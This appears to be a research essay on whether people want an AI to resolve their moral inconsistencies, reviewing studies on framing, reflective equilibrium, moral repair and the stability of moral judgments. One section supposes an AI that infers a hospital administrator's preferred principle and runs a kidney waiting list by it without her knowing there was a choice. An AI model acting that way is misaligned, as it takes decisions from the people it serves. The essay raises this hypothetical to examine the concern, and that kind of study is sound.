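# Do Ordinary People Want an AI to Resolve Their Moral Inconsistencies?

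## What would it mean for an AI to resolve someone's moral inconsistencies?

A person is morally inconsistent when they hold moral judgments, principles or values that contradict one another, for example by judging two relevantly similar cases differently. Psychologists have documented many such inconsistencies, and moral philosophers spend much of their time trying to resolve them. Some proposals for aligning AI with human values, such as coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on the moral views people would hold if they had thought them through and made them coherent. No study appears to have asked ordinary people directly whether they want this, so an answer has to draw on related research. The answer also depends heavily on what "resolving an inconsistency" means.

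### The disease problem

In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine the United States preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981). Under Program A, the students read, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose Program A. A second group, of 155, read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, and under Program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option, Program C, over the gamble.

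If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Preferring the certain outcome is defensible, and so is preferring the gamble, since both leave 200 survivors on average. But nobody can sensibly prefer certainty under one description and the gamble under the other when only the description has changed. At least one of the two answers must be mistaken, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* notes, but the experiment doesn't show which.

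Each student saw only one wording, so the study could not show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72 minus 22 percent) would have taken the certain programme under the first wording and gambled under the second. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) added in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that the reversal persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People confronted with their conflicting answers were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the certain option for lives saved and the gamble for lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky gave no counts for this, so it is an observation rather than a measurement.

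The effect is solid. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, found it in all 49 countries they studied, among 102,830 respondents. The most pointed objection is that "200 people will be saved" might mean *at least* 200, in which case the two wordings differ in substance and nobody is being inconsistent. The psychologist David Mandel argued that much of the effect is an artefact of wording, but it survived when Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem with more precise wording in *Exactly*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. It also persisted in a larger 2026 experiment, with 1,697 participants, when both options were described completely, according to the replication record in FORRT's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*.

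The interpretation of the effect is less settled. Psychologists once grouped it with "priming", the supposed power of a dirty desk or a hot drink to shift people's moral judgments, and took both as signs that such judgments are unstable. Priming has since failed to replicate. Joshua Knobe, writing on The Experimental Philosophy Blog in 2025, therefore proposed instead that people have three perfectly stable intuitions: that the safe option is right in the first version, that the risky option is right in the second, and that the right answer cannot differ between them. He reports having all three at once. If Knobe is right, an AI that resolved the inconsistency would be overruling something the person steadily thinks, rather than removing noise.

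### Four kinds of inconsistency

The disease problem is an inconsistency between two cases. In a more everyday example, people judge a moral dilemma differently when they imagine themselves in it than when they imagine someone else there, according to research by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Few would defend that difference if asked. Other pairs of cases are harder to classify. Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of several, but most would not push a man into its path to save the others. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will call this inconsistent, while someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means will say that the cases differ in a morally relevant way. Detecting an inconsistency between cases therefore requires a prior moral judgment about which differences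 are relevant, and an AI needs a source for that judgment.

An inconsistency can also lie *between a principle and a case*. The philosopher Norman Daniels gives an example in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Many people start out believing that age, like race, is morally irrelevant, so rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Suppose one of them also thinks a scarce kidney should go to a 20-year-old patient rather than an 80-year-old. To be consistent, that person would have to change the principle, the verdict, or both.

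Someone's priorities among values are inconsistent if they form a circle and are meant to hold generally. A person who puts honesty above loyalty, loyalty above kindness, and kindness above honesty has no ranking of the three, even if they believe they do. But someone who puts honesty first in one situation and kindness first in another may be responding to differences between the situations. The philosopher W. D. Ross also argued that moral principles have no fixed order. For example, preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not when the harm is slight and the promise is important.

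The clash *between belief and conduct* is the most familiar and the loosest of the four. For example, a man who thinks theft is wrong might pad his expenses. His beliefs may be entirely consistent with each other, in which case he needs to change his behaviour. If he excuses himself on grounds he would not accept from a colleague, he is also judging two similar cases differently.

Moral conflict differs from all of these, because two values can favour different actions without contradicting each other. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who felt bound to stay with his mother, who had only him to console her, and equally bound to join the fight against the Germans who had killed his brother. He could not do both, but "he ought to stay" and "he ought to go" do not contradict each other. "He ought to stay" contradicts "it is not the case that he ought to stay", which the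 student does not believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* cites a test from the philosopher Ruth Marcus, under which a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The student could meet both obligations in a world without the war, but there is no possible world in which the certain programme in the disease problem is both better and worse than the gamble.

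Some philosophers think a true dilemma would be a contradiction, but they need further premises to show it. One argument adds that if a person ought to do A and ought to do B, they ought to do both, and that if they ought to do something, they can do it. It follows that the student ought to both stay and go, and therefore that he can, which is false. Bernard Williams rejected the first premise and E. J. Lemmon the second, while others deny that real dilemmas exist and hold that one obligation always overrides the other. The dispute is unresolved, and it bears on what an AI should do with a person who feels torn. A system that treated every felt conflict as an error would dismiss one of the student's obligations, when he may be right to feel both.

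### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers' usual account of how to put moral views in order is the method of reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and Daniels developed. A teaching handout, Harvard University's *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), lays it out as a recipe:

1. Start with the moral judgments you already have, about particular cases and at any level of generality.
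2. Set aside those you made in ignorance of the facts, while upset, with something to gain, without confidence, or only for a moment. The rest are your "considered judgments".
3. Propose principles that would account for them.
4. Where a principle and a considered judgment conflict, revise one or the other.
5. Repeat until nothing conflicts.

In the kidney example, the principle that age never matters conflicts with the verdict in favour of the younger patient. After looking at more cases, the person notices that everybody ages but nobody changes race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently need not leave one person worse off than another if it applies across whole lives. They narrow the principle and keep the verdict. Daniels calls this kind of result a moral surprise. Another person might instead keep the principle and conclude that preferring the younger patient is a prejudice.

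So far this is *narrow* equilibrium, which does little more than smooth out the views a person began with. Rawls wanted a *wide* equilibrium, in which the person also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them, and may end up far from where they started. In Daniels's version, three sets of beliefs have to fit together: considered judgments, principles, and background theories about, for example, what a person is or what morality is for. These beliefs must be consistent, and some must support or explain others. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version, which in principle requires considering every plausible moral view.

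Critics object that the starting judgments may be products of bias and historical accident, and that organizing them into a system does not make them any truer. More relevant here, the method does not settle which side of a conflict to revise, and it does not assume that there is only one equilibrium to reach. Two careful people with the same starting views could reach different equilibria, and so could one person on two occasions. The method also works only through the person using it. *Reflective Equilibrium*, in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a principle, however elegant, has no force until the deliberator is persuaded by it. An AI that worked out someone's equilibrium for them would be predicting where they would end up, and there may be more than one place they could end up.

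### What an AI might do

Suppose a hospital administrator has told an AI system both that age should never count and that the younger patient should get the kidney. The system could *point out* the inconsistency by setting the two statements side by side. It could *propose* dropping the principle, changing the verdict, or narrowing the principle as Daniels does. It could *argue* for one of these options. Or it could *act*, by working out on its own that she would settle on the narrower principle and running the waiting list by it.

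She might welcome a system that points out the clash and refuse one that acts on it, without being confused. When the system points out the clash, she keeps every decision that the method of reflective equilibrium leaves to her, including whether to live with it. When it acts, it has already made those decisions, and she may never learn that there was a choice. Proposing options and arguing for one fall in between, and they are hard to tell apart because a list of options can steer her by what it leaves out. Kahneman and Tversky found a similar problem in their own example. One way to remove framing effects is to translate every version of a problem into a single standard form, but they asked whether the form for a public health policy should use total deaths, deaths from disease, or deaths from the one disease under study. Each choice favours some answers over others.

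Someone who accepts an AI in one of the four roles may still reject it in a seemingly more modest one. Plenty of people let software file their taxes but would resent a lecture on fiscal policy from it. Similarly, a person could want an AI to apply their values consistently on their behalf without wanting to discuss those values with it. Evidence that people like or dislike "moral AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which role they had in mind.

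### What counts as evidence of what people want

Researchers can ask people what they want, watch what they choose, or find out what they endorse after thinking it over. Survey answers are the easiest to collect, but wording can sway them, as it does in the disease problem. An AI that "corrects" your moral views sounds worse than one that "helps you think them through". People have more at stake when they choose, but if their choices conflict, the choices alone cannot show which ones they would stand by. What people endorse after reflection is closest to what the alignment proposals appeal to, but it is also the most sensitive to how the researcher sets up the reflection.

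The three do not always go together in the same person. The clearest demonstration comes from choices about money, not morals. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, offered participants simple rules of consistent choice, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get A over C", and asked whether they wanted the rule to make the relevant choice for them. The answer affected their pay. They said yes about 85 percent of the time, but only about 10 percent of the time for deliberately perverse versions of the same rules, so they were not just agreeing to everything. They then chose between lotteries, and those who had wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had wanted, the experimenters showed them the conflict and let them change their choices, give up the rule, or do neither. In 47 percent of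 cases they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13 percent they gave up the rule, and in just over a third they left the inconsistency in place.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) ran a similar procedure with hypothetical retirement investments and explicitly linked it to Rawls. Among the 237 Cornell students who attended both sessions, circular preferences fell from 38.1 percent of the possible instances to 5.3 percent. The students may have revised their choices because they sensed that the experimenter wanted them to. As a check, the researchers also invited revisions of choices that were already consistent, and the students changed only 1.9 percent of those, compared with 46.0 percent of the inconsistent ones. This rules out that students were simply changing their choices whenever invited to, but they may still have felt that being shown a contradiction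 meant being told to fix it.

Newer work gives reason to take the worry seriously. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) dropped the perverse rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better than they were, and called each rule a "choice assistant". They also laid out the lotteries so that participants could see what they might regret. About 70 percent of the clearly classifiable violations were now intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and in the end did not endorse it. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the 2022 data and ran a replication with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found that people treat their violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules.

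People's wish to be consistent thus seems more stable than their willingness to revise any particular judgment to achieve consistency, which varies with how the experimenter presents the conflict. The participants were making choices about their own money, where people lose little by changing their minds. A moral judgment may be harder to give up, because doing so means accepting that one was wrong about how to treat someone else.

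## Do people notice and repair inconsistencies in their own moral judgments?

An experimenter showed the people who revised their lottery choices where those choices conflicted. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to notice a conflict themselves before they can do anything about it. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think that people often notice and respond to conflicts in their moral judgments, a process they call moral consistency reasoning, and that this explains much of how moral views change over time.

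Their main example comes from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind and near death at a family's door. The family nursed him, but the mother decided they had to hand him over, since the Germans would kill them all if they found him there. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The idea of that family surrendering Marius repelled her. She could find no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and the family protected Jan. She could also have become consistent by accepting that the Oslo family should give up her son.

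The mother's two reactions concern different people, so they don't logically contradict each other. Campbell and Kumar call them *practically* inconsistent because, if the two cases were the same case, the reactions would lead to incompatible actions. A formal contradiction arises only if she also accepts that the cases are alike in every way that matters and that like cases should be treated alike.

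The philosopher Peter Singer's well-known argument about famine shows how the process runs:

1. Two cases provoke quick, intuitive reactions. Most people feel that they must rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit. They also feel free to spend spare money on luxuries when it could feed a starving child abroad.
2. Slower, deliberate thinking registers that the cases look similar and the reactions differ. It proposes a justification, such as distance, and intuition tests the proposal: does distance, in itself, seem to matter?
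3. If it does not, the person feels the inconsistency as discomfort and wants to get rid of it.
4. The person either gives up whichever reaction seems less tenable or looks for another difference between the cases.
5. A new difference calls for a new comparison, and the process starts again. Someone might say that many people could help the starving child, while only one is standing by the pond. Singer replied by adding idle bystanders to the pond and asking whether their presence lets anyone off.

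Campbell and Kumar think people are motivated to be morally consistent partly because they want to see themselves as reliable and authentic, and partly because others distrust anyone whose moral reactions they cannot predict. If so, people should notice inconsistencies in their own moral judgments and want to remove them.

The account covers less of moral life than these examples suggest. Most moral problems arise one at a time. To use consistency reasoning on them, a person has to remember or invent a second case, which takes effort and some prior idea of what makes two cases alike. The pressure on the mother depended on her seeing Jan as "one of us", a fellow Norwegian. If she had thought of him as an outsider, she might have felt no inconsistency. Consistency reasoning also doesn't help Sartre's student, who is torn between his mother and the war, because his two obligations do not arise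 from similar cases.

Consistency reasoning also mostly rules out combinations of judgments. Through it, the mother can see that she cannot both surrender Jan and protect Marius, but resolving that conflict doesn't give her a rule for the next fugitive. One suggested remedy is to follow the method of common-law courts, which draw a tentative rule from each decision and refine it as new cases come up. Here the rule might be that a family may accept serious risk to help someone in unprovoked danger, provided it has a good chance of succeeding. But that is a further step, and a person could spend a lifetime repairing conflicts one pair at a time without taking it. Even strong evidence of such repairs would therefore not show that people want their values systematised.

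### Spotting inconsistencies in oneself and in others

*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments with samples representative of the UK population, one of 814 people and one of 1,623. The researchers prompted participants to review sets of judgments for consistency. In the first experiment, participants recognised inconsistency more often in other people's moral judgments than in their own. The same was true of non-moral judgments, so the gap is not specific to morality. The second experiment replicated the finding and tested three explanations for it.

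The most obvious explanation is that people would rather not find fault with themselves. Psychologists generally expect such motivated reasoning to weaken when people have to justify their judgments to someone else, so the researchers varied whether participants had to do this, but it made no difference. If people were protecting themselves, they were probably unaware of it.

Participants spent significantly longer reviewing other people's consistency than their own, which may mean they tried harder, but the extra time accounted for only a small part of the gap.

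The researchers also considered whether people lack insight into how others think. I may know why I treated two cases differently, but when I see only your answers and not your reasons, your answers look inconsistent. The researchers treated low confidence in an assessment as a sign of limited insight, and by that measure they found no support for the idea. The measure is rough, because someone can misread another person's reasons and still feel confident.

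The gap has held up in two large samples, but nobody has yet explained most of it. Luptakova and colleagues think the gap fits the view that consistency reasoning is a social device, which works best when people examine each other's judgments.

### A second look

A person can remove an inconsistency without recognising it. In *Fallible but improvable*, presented at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi gave people a chance to answer moral questions again. They ran a pilot with 148 participants, then an exploratory study with 451, and then a confirmatory online experiment with 1,313.

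Each participant judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers regarded the two cases in each pair as morally equivalent. In a second round, one group saw the cases again one at a time (*separate evaluation*). Another group saw the two cases in each pair together on one screen (*joint evaluation*). A third group also saw the pairs together, but first the researchers showed them their initial answers and asked whether those answers were consistent.

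The researchers measured inconsistency as the difference between the two answers in each pair. Someone who answers 2 to one case and 5 to the matching case scores 3 for that pair. The scores for the five pairs add up to a total between 0 (complete consistency) and 25.

| | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation | Joint evaluation with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs inconsistent in the first round | 61% | 60% | 63% |
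| Of these, fully resolved | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Of these, reduced or fully resolved | 56% | 68% | 66% |
| Of these, unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Of these, made worse | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Average score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction in score | 23% | 38% | 48% |

Across all three groups, 62 percent of the 6,565 pairs of answers were inconsistent at first. Any difference counted as an inconsistency, even a 4 against a 5. The answers in inconsistent pairs initially differed by about 1.7 points on average, so many of the inconsistencies were probably differences of degree, not reversals. In the second round, participants fully resolved 46 percent of the inconsistencies and left 30 percent unchanged.

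Some of that repair could be luck. About 38 percent of pairs matched in the first round. If everyone had answered at random in both rounds, with the same odds each time, about 38 percent of the pairs that didn't match in the first round would have matched in the second. Under separate evaluation, participants fully resolved 38 percent of their inconsistencies, which is no more than chance would produce.

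The score is more informative because it also includes the pairs that matched at the start. If answers had merely varied by chance as much as they did the first time, some gaps would have closed, others would have opened, and the average score would have stayed the same. Completely random answers would have produced an average score of nearly 10, because two random picks on a six-point scale differ by almost two points on average and there were five pairs. The average fell from 5.16 to 3.16, and it fell in every group, so participants must have closed old gaps without opening as many new ones. This does not prove that they were trying to be consistent, since they would also have lowered their scores by drifting towards the middle of the scale or by answering more carefully the second time.

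Comparing the groups avoids part of this difficulty. Everyone answered twice, but the score fell by 38 percent for those who saw the pairs together and by 23 percent for those who saw the cases singly. The difference was statistically significant (p < .001), though modest. Seeing two cases together evidently lowered the score more than repetition alone.

Asking people directly about their consistency had little detectable effect beyond that of showing them the cases together. Inconsistency fell by an average of 48 percent with the prompt and 38 percent without it, but the difference was not significant (p = .069). Participants who received the prompt fully resolved about the same share of their inconsistencies as those who only saw the cases together, and left slightly more of them unchanged. A larger study might detect a small effect of the prompt, but most of the improvement occurred without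 it.

This result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of Campbell and Kumar's account, in which a person feels an inconsistency and then tries to remove it. People who openly recognised their inconsistency did reduce it more. But some participants became more consistent without acknowledging an inconsistency, and others acknowledged one and left it alone. Campbell and Kumar could reply that the discomfort need not reach the point where a person would report it. That may be right, but it makes their account harder to test.

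Some participants who left a recognised inconsistency in place may have run out of patience with an online survey. Others may have felt what Knobe describes with the disease problem, where both judgments still seem right and so does the demand that they agree. The figures do not separate these two groups, though an AI would have good reason to treat them differently.

### Which cases belong together

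Joint evaluation makes people more consistent, but it also changes their views. Barak-Corren and colleagues (2016) studied a pair of dilemmas that people usually judge differently, apparently because the harm is intended in one and a side effect in the other. When participants considered the two together, they dropped this distinction. Some favoured acting in both cases, as a utilitarian would, and others rejected acting in both. Each group became more consistent, but the two groups moved further apart. An AI that made everyone's moral views coherent could therefore leave a society more divided.

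Judging two acts together can even reverse which one people consider worse. In *Moral preference reversals*, Rebekah Sager and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants in total. When people rated the acts separately, they thought it was worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. When they saw the acts together, they thought the indirect killing was worse. A plausible reason is that the number of lives saved stands out only when there is another number to compare it with, while a direct killing is disturbing on its own.

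Judging two cases side by side gives people more information than judging each alone, but it also draws their attention to whatever is easy to compare, and other considerations may fade. Someone who judges a direct killing more harshly in isolation may be responding to a feature of the act that deserves that weight. Neither way of asking can be assumed to show what the person really thinks. An AI that "points out" an inconsistency by putting two cases next to each other is therefore already influencing the answer, even if it never argues for one.

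In *Fallible but improvable*, the researchers also decided which cases were equivalent, so a participant who saw a relevant difference that the researchers had missed would still have been scored as inconsistent.

The problem is even clearer when judgments are measured against a principle. Luptáková (2025), in *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, presented health-rationing dilemmas to a representative UK sample of 389 people. The principles that health planners commonly use give priority to the more severely ill when two groups are equally large, and allow enough very small burdens to outweigh one very large one. But 44 percent of respondents did not always put the more severely ill first, and most of the others refused to let very small burdens add up without limit.

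Luptáková calls this mismatch "case-principle inconsistency". The name is slightly misleading, since the principles belonged to the planners. A respondent who thinks that no number of headaches could outweigh a death has not contradicted their own beliefs, and Luptáková offers possible justifications for some of the departures from the principles. An AI that judged coherence by the planners' principles would find errors throughout the sample, but much of what it counted as error would be disagreement with the planners.

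### The same question on another day

People can also judge the same case differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the details and the positions of the patients to make these repeats harder to recognise.

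In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants almost never changed their answers when easy comparisons were repeated. Other repeated comparisons were close calls. In one, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work afterwards. The group split almost evenly between the two patients, but individuals gave their own more usual answer 86 percent of the time.

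The results were similar for the other close calls, where people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. At that rate, two answers picked at random from the same person would disagree about one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated comparison the same way each time.

Carelessness does not seem to explain these inconsistencies. On close calls, people took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones. In the comparison just described, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. Answers were least stable when the two patients ranked almost equally on the person's own priorities, which the researchers estimated from that person's choices across all the comparisons. Participants also had to confirm each choice before continuing, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials. They were apparently content with each answer when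 they gave it, including the ones that conflicted.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found much the same. The 404 people it analysed each completed three to five sessions, and they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the weight that person gave to things like years of life or past crimes was shifting. Both the answers and the weights were relatively unstable for 153 participants and relatively stable for 147.

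The stable participants changed too, relying more and more on the few features they considered most important. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may equally have been working out what they thought, in which case their later answers are the better guide to their values. An AI ought to ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the two can't be distinguished from a record of choices. Less stable participants were also harder to predict. One standard type of model, trained separately on each person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

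Dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others produce similar results, so the instability in people's answers about kidney allocation may not be due only to the topic's unfamiliarity. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found that between 8 and 20 percent of participants reversed their judgment about whether someone should make the sacrifice. Most participants changed a few of their ratings, and the changes did not come mainly from a fickle minority. Each person's overall pattern across the dilemmas stayed fairly stable, perhaps because the changes averaged out. In an earlier thesis, Rehren (2020) found that answers to two standard moral questionnaires were about as stable as judgments about sacrificial dilemmas. Reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain the shifts that did occur.

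This instability complicates the results on repair. If a person's answer to the same case shifts by a point from one occasion to the next, their answers to two equivalent cases will often differ by a point too, even if their underlying views don't conflict. Joint evaluation would shrink such gaps even for someone who didn't care about consistency, because they would give both answers at the same moment and in the same mood. This effect may account for part of the apparent moral repair in *Fallible but improvable*. Both rounds also took place in the same short online experiment, so the results can't show whether participants would have stood by their repairs a week later.

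An AI could help with this kind of wavering without changing anyone's principles. Keswani and colleagues suggest that where people deliberate afresh over every case, a system could follow their current preferences and point out repeated questions they had answered differently. Many people would presumably be glad to know that they had chosen between the same two kidney patients differently on different days. They would still decide what to do about the inconsistency, as participants have in every experiment on repair.

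In *Fallible but improvable*, the researchers chose the cases and how to present them on screen, but the participants revised their own answers. They could change either judgment, change both partway, or leave a gap they had acknowledged. An AI that made their judgments consistent would also have to close the gaps they had chosen to leave, against the only preference they had expressed about them. Participants' willingness to revise their own answers therefore does not show that they would want someone else to do it.

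The better case for outside help comes from the finding that people notice inconsistency more readily in others than in themselves. According to a London School of Economics news item, *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers take this as a reason to ask other people to scrutinise our moral views. Even if this would be good for people, it doesn't show that they want it. The finding also gives some reason to think they don't, since people who haven't noticed an inconsistency have no particular reason to seek help fixing it.

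## When two moral views clash, which one do people give up?

Many people who eat bacon would be appalled to see dogs kept the way factory farms keep pigs. If they also think that nothing important separates the two animals, they hold four beliefs that cannot all be true:

1. Treating dogs this way is wrong.
2. Treating pigs this way is acceptable.
3. Pigs and dogs do not differ in any way that matters here.
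4. Cases that do not differ in any way that matters deserve the same verdict.

Rejecting any one of these beliefs restores consistency. A person can stop eating pork, decide that dogs don't deserve better treatment than pigs, or find a relevant difference between the two, perhaps that people have made dogs their companions. Few would reject the fourth belief. When a principle clashes with a case, as in Daniels's kidney example, a person can also abandon or narrow the principle. Or they may reject nothing outright and become a little less sure of each belief until the tension is bearable.

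The four beliefs can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which to drop. People's choice seems to depend partly on how firmly they hold each belief and partly on how they come across the conflict.

### A principle against a case

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) set a popular principle against a case where most people reject the principle's implication. The principle was that when lives are at stake, you should save as many as you can by "whatever means necessary". The case, known as Transplant, asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person and use their organs to save five dying patients.

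In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. The last story was Transplant for one group and unrelated to morality for a control group. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider without numbers, which made answers hard to remember and repeat later. The Transplant group's agreement was 0.79 standard deviations lower than the control group's. About six hours later the gap was 0.59 standard deviations, and the Transplant group's ratings had not reliably changed.

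A second experiment, with 373 people, included some who rated the principle only in the later session. Among them, a randomly chosen member of the control group agreed with the principle more than a randomly chosen member of the Transplant group 67 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if Transplant had made no difference. People therefore seem to have revised the principle even when nobody asked them about it straight away. About two thirds of participants in each experiment did not return for the second session, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did.

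It is less clear what these people revised. Someone who agrees that doctors should do whatever is necessary to save lives may be thinking of long shifts and risky operations, not of killing a bystander. On reading Transplant, they would have noticed how much the sentence covered and rejected a reading they had never accepted. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have read the principle in this weaker way, though they think the stronger reading is more likely. An AI that presented such a case would be clarifying a person's values if they had held the weaker reading, and changing them if they had held the stronger one.

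The experiment's design also made people more likely to give up the principle than their judgment of the case. Participants had already judged the case when they rated the principle, and hardly anyone approves of taking the organs. People might keep the principle if the case were less clear-cut or if they had defended the principle in public. Horne and colleagues suggest that people with strong enough convictions may deny that the case bears on the principle.

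Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, found a looser connection between people's general commitments and their verdicts on particular cases. She asked 336 people, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, about lying, stealing, torture, murder, assassination and forced sterilisation. They could call each act never permissible, permissible if it did more good than harm, or obligatory in those circumstances. They also judged one or both of the trolley cases: diverting the trolley (Switch) and pushing a man into its path (Push).

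People whose general answers gave more weight to outcomes were more willing to sacrifice the one person, but the correlations ranged only from 0.17 to 0.36. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in people's verdicts. Most of the participants who gave more weight to outcomes still judged Push and Switch differently, although both acts kill one person to save five.

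Seeing the two cases side by side changed only this outcome-minded group's ratings. They rated Switch as less permissible and Push as more permissible than similar people who had seen just one of the cases, so they adjusted both judgments slightly instead of giving up either one. The gap between the other participants' ratings did not shrink, which makes sense if they thought that pushing a man and diverting a train were different kinds of act. People's general commitments may therefore have less influence on their first reaction to a case than on whether they see two reactions as conflicting.

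Lombrozo also varied whether people stated their commitments before or after judging the trolley cases, and the order did not affect either set of answers. This seems to conflict with the finding that a single case can make people revise a principle. The results probably differ because Transplant directly contradicts the principle about saving the most lives, while nothing in a trolley case directly contradicts a view about lying or torture. People may revise only the beliefs that a case visibly challenges.

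### When everything moves

The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell offered a more general account in *Deontological Coherence* (2016). They think a person making a moral decision adjusts many beliefs at once until most of them support one option. Psychologists call this change a *coherence shift*. On this view, asking which of two beliefs "gave way" can be misleading, because the decision and the reasons for it change together.

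Holyoak had earlier studied such shifts with the legal scholar Dan Simon, using an invented lawsuit in which a company sued an investor over a damaging message he had posted on an electronic bulletin board. Before reading about the case, participants gave their opinions on the general points it would raise, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. These opinions did not consistently favour either side. After reaching a verdict, participants answered the same questions again, and nearly all their opinions now supported the side they had chosen, whether that was the company or the investor.

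Coherence of this kind is weak evidence that someone has thought a matter through, because it can develop while they are deciding, and they may not realise that their opinions used to be more mixed. An AI that asked people for their principles only after they had decided a case would get principles already adjusted to fit the decision.

### The order of the cases

If people adjust their verdicts and principles to fit each other, it may matter which they consider first. Some philosophers thought that training would protect against this. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes their "expertise defense", which holds that the unsteady judgments of untrained people are weak evidence about professionals.

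The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested the idea by showing trolley cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, gave these figures for the share of each group that rated Push and Switch as morally equivalent:

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
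|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Most people who judge Push first think it wrong, and many then condemn Switch as well. Most who judge Switch first approve of it, but they do not go on to approve of Push. People hold their verdict on Push more firmly, so they change their verdict on Switch to match it.

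Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order of cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed. At the end of the questionnaire, they asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. People usually cite this doctrine to justify approving of Switch and rejecting Push. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62 percent endorsed it, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen Push first. When the order of two other cases, about moral luck, had an influence in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. All of these philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered. The order had apparently influenced many philosophers' verdicts, and they had then chosen a principle to match.

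Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the effect in a larger study of 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, reported in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who claimed expertise on these very problems, and those who said they already had stable opinions about them. Philosophers were no better than the other academics at resisting the wording of the disease problem and a similar case about a nuclear accident. Seventy-nine percent chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32 percent when they were described as lives saved.

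Reflection had one effect, which was to make people less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same. Only 39 percent of those who had to stop and think did so, compared with 54 percent of the others. Given time, people apparently became better at finding differences, or more inclined to trust the ones they already felt. This is a little worrying for anyone who expects reflection to make moral views more consistent.

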